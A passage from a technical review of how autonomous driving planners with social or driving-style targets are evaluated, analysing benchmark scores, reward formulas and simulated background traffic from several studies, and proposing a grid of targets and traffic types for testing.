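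The replayed traffic also limits the result. Zheng and colleagues say a test with dense, reactive traffic is still needed to establish whether they can control closeness independently.

### When the score moves with the style

Hao and colleagues take a different approach to the same benchmark. They argue that a single standard is unfair to planners with different styles, since an aggressive driver may find acceptable what a conservative one finds abrupt. Their adjusted score keeps the collision and drivable-area terms and changes the other three:

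| Part of the score | Aggressive | Normal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on acceleration and jerk | 20% looser | Unchanged | 20% tighter |
| Shortest acceptable time to collision | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Progress | Close to the recorded human's distance | Close to the recorded human's distance | Close to the recorded human's distance |

Under these rules, a plan that would lead to a collision in 0.9 seconds passes the check if the scene's label is aggressive and fails it otherwise. If a planner responds to an aggressive label by accepting smaller margins, its time-to-collision subscore may not fall. The adjusted subscores can show whether a planner drives in the requested style, but a constant subscore is not evidence that safety stayed the same.

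The new progress term is better at detecting a car that stops driving:

progress score = max(1 − 1.2 × ((car's distance − human's distance) / tolerance)², 0).

The tolerance ranges from 3 to 7 metres, depending on how far the human drove. If the human covered 30 metres in four seconds, the tolerance is 6 metres, and a car scores zero if it stays still or drives 6 metres further than the human, even safely. A stationary car scores zero whenever the human moved more than about 2.7 metres.

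That protection is weakest for the conservative style, because the human drivers in those scenes were often barely moving. Zheng and colleagues examined the labels and found a median speed of 0.45 metres per second in conservative scenes. At that speed the human covers 1.8 metres, and a car that stays put still scores 0.57 for progress. It scores 1 if the human did not move. Standing still may be the right response in these scenes, but a test that consists mostly of waiting cannot show whether a conservative planner would set off again.

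The collision and drivable-area terms use the same standard for every style, so they can still reveal lost competence. They did for AD-MLP, a simple planner that does not use cameras, which left the drivable area more often once it received the style label. Its drivable-area term fell from 77.68 to 73.23 and its total score from 63.72 to 60.02. The other three planners improved. DiffusionDrive's total rose from 79.33 to 84.10, its collision term from 96.66 to 97.81 and its drivable-area term from 91.45 to 93.45. The gains in those two terms are better evidence than the total that the style label did not make DiffusionDrive less competent.

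Little of the improvement comes from the label leaking information about the recorded drive. Hao and colleagues derived the label partly from the driver's speed and acceleration in the same scene, so it contains a hint of how far the human went. When they removed this hint by using one fixed label for all scenes, DiffusionDrive still scored between 83.04 and 83.90.

### Alignment measured inside the network

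Surmann and colleagues train a single policy to handle every mixture of four preferences: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A separate core reward for progress and safe driving stays the same whatever the passenger prefers.

Surmann and colleagues train with a critic, a network that estimates how much of each reward the car will collect in future. They define preference alignment as the average angle between the requested preferences and the critic's estimates. Smaller angles are better, and their best design reaches 11.3°. This angle is based on predictions, whereas Koev's realised angle is based on rewards that the car actually collected. Training also explicitly penalises a nearly identical angle, so a low value partly shows that training reduced that penalty.

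In the paper's comparison of image-processing networks, this angle was a poor indicator of how well the car drove. With a smaller network, the angle was almost identical at 11.33°, but the driving score fell from 42 to 19 and route completion fell from 57% to 33%.

Tests of the policy's behaviour give better evidence that it responds to preferences. Average speed rose with the weight on speed, acceleration rose with the weight on aggressiveness, and jerk fell with the weight on comfort. Wang and colleagues compared *Drive My Way* with a version of this method, which scored between 0.25 and 0.58 on behaviour-based alignment for four drivers. The settings differ, but a method can evidently have a small angle in its critic and still produce driving that rarely resembles the intended driver's.

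Surmann and colleagues conclude that their policy maintains its driving performance as preferences change. The driving score of 42 does not test this, because it is an average over 540 preference mixtures, and they report no result for a policy trained on the core reward alone. Some mixtures could also fail without this being visible in the average. For instance, the comfort reward is a constant 1.2 per step minus penalties for changes in speed and steering, so a stationary car receives the maximum. In the one turn they show in detail, the comfort-oriented car did reach its goal, at about 2 metres per second.

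### When "no loss" is a fair conclusion

To show that following a requested style does not reduce driving competence, a planner must be compared with one that had the same extra training but no requested style. The fixed-weight version of *Drive My Way* comes closest to that baseline. The comparison suggests that conservative instructions do not worsen collisions or route completion, although they make trips much longer. Aggressive instructions appear to lower performance by several percentage points. Wang and colleagues would need repeated training runs to show that the half-point gain under conservative instructions is not due to chance.

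The planner also has to adopt the style to a meaningful degree. Zheng and colleagues meet this condition, since their harshness measure rises or falls steadily as they increase α while the base planner stays fixed. Their results support the claim that adopting a style reduces driving competence only a little, at least for short plans among vehicles that do not react. Dong and colleagues show that fine-tuning improved a weak planner, but their planner moved too little towards its target drivers to establish that a planner can match a person's style without driving less competently.

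An unchanged driving score, even with a good reference, is not enough to evaluate a style that affects people outside the car. An experimenter could run the same reactive scenes with and without the requested style and record how long other drivers waited and how hard they braked.

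## Changing the other drivers in the simulator

Running the same scenes with and without a requested style shows the style's effect only with the simulated drivers used in those scenes. Pushing in looks safe if those drivers always brake for the car under test, while a patient car may wait until time runs out if they never make room. The same social target can therefore appear to worsen driving performance in one simulator but not in another.

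In this invented example, cars pass a junction at random, one every 3 seconds on average, and crossing takes 4 seconds. An egoistic policy goes at once. A considerate policy waits for a gap of 8 seconds, so that nobody has to slow down. When the passing cars do not react, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

average wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q,

where q is the number of cars per second.

| Policy | Drivers brake for a car in their way | Drivers never react | One driver in four makes room |
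|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | No collisions | Collides in 74% of attempts | Collides in 55% of attempts |
| Waits for an 8-second gap | Waits 32 s on average | Waits 32 s on average | Waits at most 12 s on average |

In the first column, the egoistic policy looks better on every measure of the car's own driving. Koev's reactive cars come closest to that column. The considerate policy gains nothing from drivers who brake only once a car is in their way, because it never gets in their way. Its wait also grows very quickly with the gap it requires. Requiring a 12-second gap would raise the average wait to two and a half minutes. Halving the traffic would cut the wait for an 8-second gap from 32 seconds to 9.

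### One merging policy in three kinds of traffic

*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) tested a single policy among three kinds of simulated drivers. The test car must merge from a ramp into a single lane of traffic, controlling only its acceleration.

One study trained the policy jointly for the merging car and eight cars on the highway. Each car has its own reward for staying near 15 metres per second and accelerating gently, and when two cars get too close, both receive the same penalty. These rewards make the task a potential game, in which one function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a car's total reward whenever that car alone changes its policy. Training can therefore search for a Nash equilibrium by increasing the potential.

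Yan and Liu's potential function is the sum of every car's reward, although they describe the cars' objectives as self-centred. Training one shared network to increase this sum favours cars that make room for one another. In one of their examples, the cars ahead of a gap speed up and those behind it slow down, which widens the gap before the merging car arrives.

They then put the merging car in 500 scenarios with each kind of traffic. The equilibrium cars use the trained policy, the rule-based cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and the constant-speed cars do not respond to anything. The figures are averages over five random seeds, so the collision counts may not be whole numbers.

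| | Equilibrium cars | Rule-based cars | Constant-speed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 500 scenarios | 0 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Failed merges in 500 scenarios | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merging car's average speed | 11.0 m/s | 5.7 m/s | 1.8 m/s |

Yan and Liu compare the constant-speed cars to distracted or uncooperative drivers but do not analyse the collisions, which occurred in about 3% of scenarios. A likely cause is that these cars neither open a gap nor slow down for a car that has just merged. If a car merges at 10 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a constant-speed car travelling at 15, it will be hit after four seconds unless it speeds up, whereas a rule-based car behind it would brake.

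A second policy, which learned to merge alone among rule-based cars, supports this explanation. It had no collisions with the first two kinds of traffic and 15.6 with the third, almost the same as the jointly trained policy's figure. The collisions therefore seem to come more from the traffic than from the training method. Some starting positions may leave no safe way to merge at constant speed, but the published totals do not show whether the two policies crashed in the same scenarios.

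The collision and failure counts also do not reflect a large loss of speed. The car does equally well on these measures among equilibrium and rule-based cars, but it drives only half as fast among the rule-based ones. It has no failed merges even at 1.8 metres per second, because a merge fails only if dense traffic keeps the car from passing the merge point at all.

The choice of traffic also changes the comparison between policies. The second policy accelerates about five to six times as hard as the jointly trained one in the first two kinds of traffic. It is faster by 1.0 metre per second among equilibrium cars and by 4.0 among rule-based cars. Someone testing only in rule-based traffic would therefore conclude that the gentler, jointly trained policy loses four times as much speed as it does among equilibrium cars.

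On 100 merges from recorded highway traffic, the ranking of the two policies reversed. The jointly trained policy was slightly faster (7.1 against 6.8 metres per second) and had no collisions, while the second policy had 3.6. Neither policy has a target angle, but the ranking of an egoistic and a prosocial policy could reverse in the same way.

### Two controls instead of one angle

*SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generates traffic with adjustable social preferences, since constant-speed and rule-based cars do not cover the range from helpful to hostile drivers. A model that handles images and text takes a recorded scene and outputs a possible interaction between two vehicles, such as a contested lane change. A language model turns this interaction into a goal reward. A diffusion model then generates paths for all the vehicles by gradually removing random noise, favouring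 paths with a higher total reward at every step.

Each driver's reward has the form

total reward = λ × [cos(angle) × own wellbeing + sin(angle) × other's wellbeing] + goal reward.

Wellbeing here covers safety, comfort and ordinary driving rules such as keeping to the lane and maintaining speed. The angle sets the social orientation, and λ sets how much wellbeing counts relative to the goal.

Tian and colleagues added the second control because they think a single angle can't reliably distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own safety and little about anyone else's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. Both can have the same angle, even though only the reckless driver would take a dangerous gap.

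They also object to including another driver's goals in the social reward, because a driver usually cannot see those goals. But a turn signal often reveals them. Their own formula also still counts some of the delay a driver causes, because wellbeing includes maintaining speed.

The table shows what the two controls do to the weights in the formula.

| Driver | λ | Angle | Weight on own wellbeing | Weight on other's wellbeing | Weight on goal |
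|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reckless | 0.3 | 0° | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Considerate | 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Considerate but in a hurry | 0.3 | 45° | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

In theory, this answers the objection, because the controls together can produce any pair of weights on the two drivers' wellbeing, so a selfish driver is no longer the same as a reckless one. This works only because the goal has its own term outside the brackets. Without that term, λ would multiply the whole reward, and changing it would not affect the best behaviour.

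The generated traffic gives weaker support. A close encounter is a scenario in which the time to a collision falls below 4 seconds.

| λ | Angle | Close encounters | Peak acceleration | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 67.27% | 8.11 m/s² | 0.37 |
| 1 | 45° | 63.64% | 7.97 m/s² | 0.48 |
| 1 | −45° | 72.73% | 8.16 m/s² | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.45% | 8.17 m/s² | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.09% | 8.28 m/s² | 0.69 |

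All the encounter percentages are multiples of 1/55, which suggests a test of 55 scenarios. If so, the change from selfish to reckless (λ from 1 to 0.3) adds one close encounter, and the intermediate setting has one fewer than the selfish driver. Peak acceleration barely changes. Only the goal reward changes substantially, as expected when the goal counts for relatively more. The results therefore show that lowering λ makes drivers pursue their goals harder, but not that it makes them more dangerous. Tian and colleagues report no setting that combines a low λ with an angle other than 0°.

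The prosocial driver (45°) also has a higher goal reward than the selfish driver, while the competitive driver (−45°) has a lower one. The prosocial and competitive drivers both give their own wellbeing a weight of 0.71, so that weight cannot explain the difference between them. Competing may spoil the manoeuvre for both the competitive driver and the other driver involved, although a single set of scenarios is weak evidence for this.

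The formula could be more useful for the car under test than for the traffic. The angle does not affect the weight of the goal reward, so even a fully altruistic car keeps a reason to arrive. In the invented junction of the first section, suppose the car's own payoff is its goal reward, nothing else affects its own wellbeing, and λ is 1. At 90°, going first then scores 2, waiting for a gap scores 3 and never crossing scores 1. Never crossing scores highest only if λ is above 3, whereas under the original formula it scores highest at any angle above 72°. Tian and colleagues did not test the formula on the car under test. They claim in their abstract that the traffic improves the robustness of driving policies, but their reported experiments measure only the traffic itself.

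### Learned cars with no collision avoidance

The best target for a car can also depend on the targets of the cars it meets. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two automated cars at an unsignalised junction. The cars may collide if both put efficiency first, and both wait if they put safety first. They get through most easily when one favours efficiency and the other safety.

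Their method, PCMA, gives each car a small network that sets the car's weights on efficiency and safety from its observations, and training encourages these weights to differ between cars. They tested it at a four-way intersection in the CARLA simulator, with up to ten learned cars at a time during training. Each car follows a fixed route, and its policy sets only a target speed of up to 45 kilometres per hour. SAC and MAPPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, included for comparison. The "neither" column is calculated from the success and collision rates.

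| Reward profile | Method | Success | Collisions | Neither | Cars through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | SAC | 68.6% | 31.4% | 0% | 1,692 |
| Cooperative | MAPPO | 55.4% | 42.5% | 2.1% | 1,417 |
| Cooperative | PCMA | 69.6% | 30.4% | 0% | 1,716 |
| Competitive | SAC | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 1,674 |
| Competitive | MAPPO | 42.1% | 23.3% | 34.6% | 1,066 |
| Competitive | PCMA | 68.0% | 23.3% | 8.7% | 1,192 |

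The two profiles have the same reward values, although their names suggest different social targets. Both give 300 for completing the route, subtract 400 for a collision and 0.8 per step, and add a little for progress. Wang and colleagues list the profiles as separate settings and call the second objective interaction risk instead of safety in the competitive one, but that objective depends on collisions in both. The two SAC results therefore look more like repetitions of one experiment than tests of different social targets, as do the two MAPPO results.

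MAPPO's results show how misleading the labels could be. Its collision rate is nearly half as high under the competitive profile, although its reward is the same. The competitive results also vary widely between training runs, with a success rate of 42.1 ± 30.3% and a collision rate of 23.3 ± 17.6%. These figures would fit two ordinary runs and a third in which no car arrived or crashed. If the policy in that third run learned to stand still, training failed, because standing still scores badly under this reward.

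PCMA's collision rate is 7.1 percentage points lower under the competitive profile than under the other, but 8.7% of its competitive trips end in neither an arrival nor a collision. Fewer trips reach either outcome, which accounts for about 2.6 of the 7.1 points. The rest could be chance, since the competitive collision rate has a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The success rate hardly changes, while the number of cars that get through per hour falls by 30%.

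Wang and colleagues removed rule-based right-of-way and collision avoidance so that collisions would reflect the learned policy. If every car had automatic emergency braking, a reckless policy and a careful one might both have few collisions, and the difference between them would appear only as hard braking or lost time.

The high collision rates are also partly due to the reward. If the step penalty applies at every simulation step, a car that waits 500 steps loses as much reward as one that crashes, and an episode can last 2,400 steps. A car on a real road would normally have a braking system that overrides its policy, so a 30% collision rate in the simulator is not an estimate of its crash risk. Testing the same policy with and without such a system would show how often the system prevents a collision.

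### Drivers who misjudge the scene

Reward weights describe what a driver cares about, but a tired driver may care about safety and still brake too late. *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents HDSim, a system that simulates such drivers by changing what they perceive. Every background car has the same competent driving policy, and a language model writes code that distorts the policy's view of the road. An aggressive driver sees the vehicle ahead as further away than it is, and a drunk driver sees straight lane markings as curved.

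Thirty of these cars surrounded the planner under test in CARLA. The table gives results for InterFuser, the strongest of six planners. The driving score is defined as in Bench2Drive.

| Surrounding drivers | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100% |
| Cautious | 78.1 | 100% |
| Distracted | 64.6 | 100% |
| Fatigued | 61.9 | 100% |
| Drunk | 47.7 | 61.2% |
| Aggressive | 45.5 | 100% |
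| Mixture of three styles | 63.1 | 87.3% |

Cautious traffic alone lowers InterFuser's score by more than a fifth. InterFuser still finishes every route, so the drop comes from infractions, perhaps because the planner does not anticipate heavy braking by cautious drivers. Cautious traffic can therefore make a car look less competent, and an experimenter could mistake this for an effect of the car's own social target.

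The mixture combines cautious, distracted drivers with aggressive, drunk ones and fatigued, distracted ones. It lowers the score by 36.9%, less than any of the three groups does on its own (48.3%, 64.7% and 60.0%). Li and colleagues suggest that conflicting styles offset one another. Averaging the results from uniform traffic would therefore poorly predict performance in mixed traffic.

Li and colleagues also tested the styled drivers themselves in normal traffic. The driving score fell from a baseline of 91.2 by 3.2 for a cautious driver and by 12.0 for an aggressive one. A cautious style thus seems to reduce one driver's competence only slightly in normal traffic.

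When the other drivers were aggressive, the planner AIM lost 67.6% of its score and LMDrive, a planner that uses a language model, lost 21.9%. Li and colleagues consider planners such as LMDrive more stable. But LMDrive scored only 19.8 among normal drivers and completed about a quarter of its route, so it met fewer drivers who could have caused it trouble.

To check whether the simulated drivers were realistic, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on recorded trajectories that five people had labelled by driving style. The classifiers scored about 98 out of 100 at recognising the simulated aggressive and cautious drivers, but only 45 on the distracted ones. The results for distracted traffic are therefore weaker evidence about real distracted drivers.

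*Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used mistaken beliefs for training instead of testing. Its background cars were given angles between 0° and 90° and had access to one another's angles. A second network then fed nearby cars a false angle for the car under test. If the false angle indicated that the car under test was altruistic, a nearby car might, for example, pull out as though that car would yield.

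The background cars' driving policies stayed fixed during this stage, so those cars could be misled but could not learn to ram the car under test. Zhang and colleagues then took six policies trained in different traffic and tested them at an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout, for 192,000 episodes in total. They report that the policy trained among misinformed cars did significantly better in almost all the traffic that was not part of its training. Its reward had no social term, so the experiment shows the value of varied training traffic but does not test how a social target would affect that advantage.

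### A grid of targets and traffic

An experimenter could combine these ideas by testing several social targets in several kinds of traffic from identical starting positions. With four targets, five training runs per target, and 1,000 episodes per run in each of four kinds of traffic, the experiment would need 80,000 episodes, less than half as many as Zhang and colleagues ran. Each cell in the grid of targets and traffic gives the outcome to check for.

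| Social target | Rule-based cars that brake | Constant-speed cars | Human-like mixture of aggressive and cautious drivers | Copies of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0°) | Arrivals gained by making others brake | Collisions when nobody brakes | Reference for the target cost | Collisions when nobody yields |
| Prosocial (45°) | Long waits without courtesy | Skill at finding natural gaps | Use of gaps that others offer | Deadlock |
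| Altruistic (90°), goal outside the angle | Whether the goal keeps the car moving | Timeouts in dense traffic | Whether the car goes when someone lets it in | Deadlock in its most likely form |
| Close to human driving | Waits for courtesy that never comes | Collisions from expecting others to react | Performance in the traffic it learned to resemble | Habits that only copies share |

Comparing policies within a column shows how much each target reduces competence in that traffic, while comparing across a row shows how much a policy relies on other drivers. For example, if the egoistic policy arrives in 90% of episodes among rule-based cars and 60% among constant-speed cars, a third of its arrivals among rule-based cars depended on those cars reacting.

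The most informative comparison measures the prosocial target's effect in both kinds of traffic. Suppose the target lowers the arrival rate by 25 percentage points among rule-based cars and by 8 in the human-like mixture. Then the target conflicts with driving far less than the rule-based test suggests, and the other 17 points come from the difference in traffic. A 25-point loss in both would be much stronger evidence that the target itself impairs driving.

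Training each policy separately in each kind of traffic would show whether it does badly only because it wasn't trained in the traffic it is tested in. If a prosocial policy does badly in the human-like mixture after training among rule-based cars, but does well after training in the mixture, the designer should change the training traffic and keep the target. Repeating the grid at half the traffic density would show whether a prosocial car that times out cannot cross at all or only needs longer gaps than busy traffic provides.
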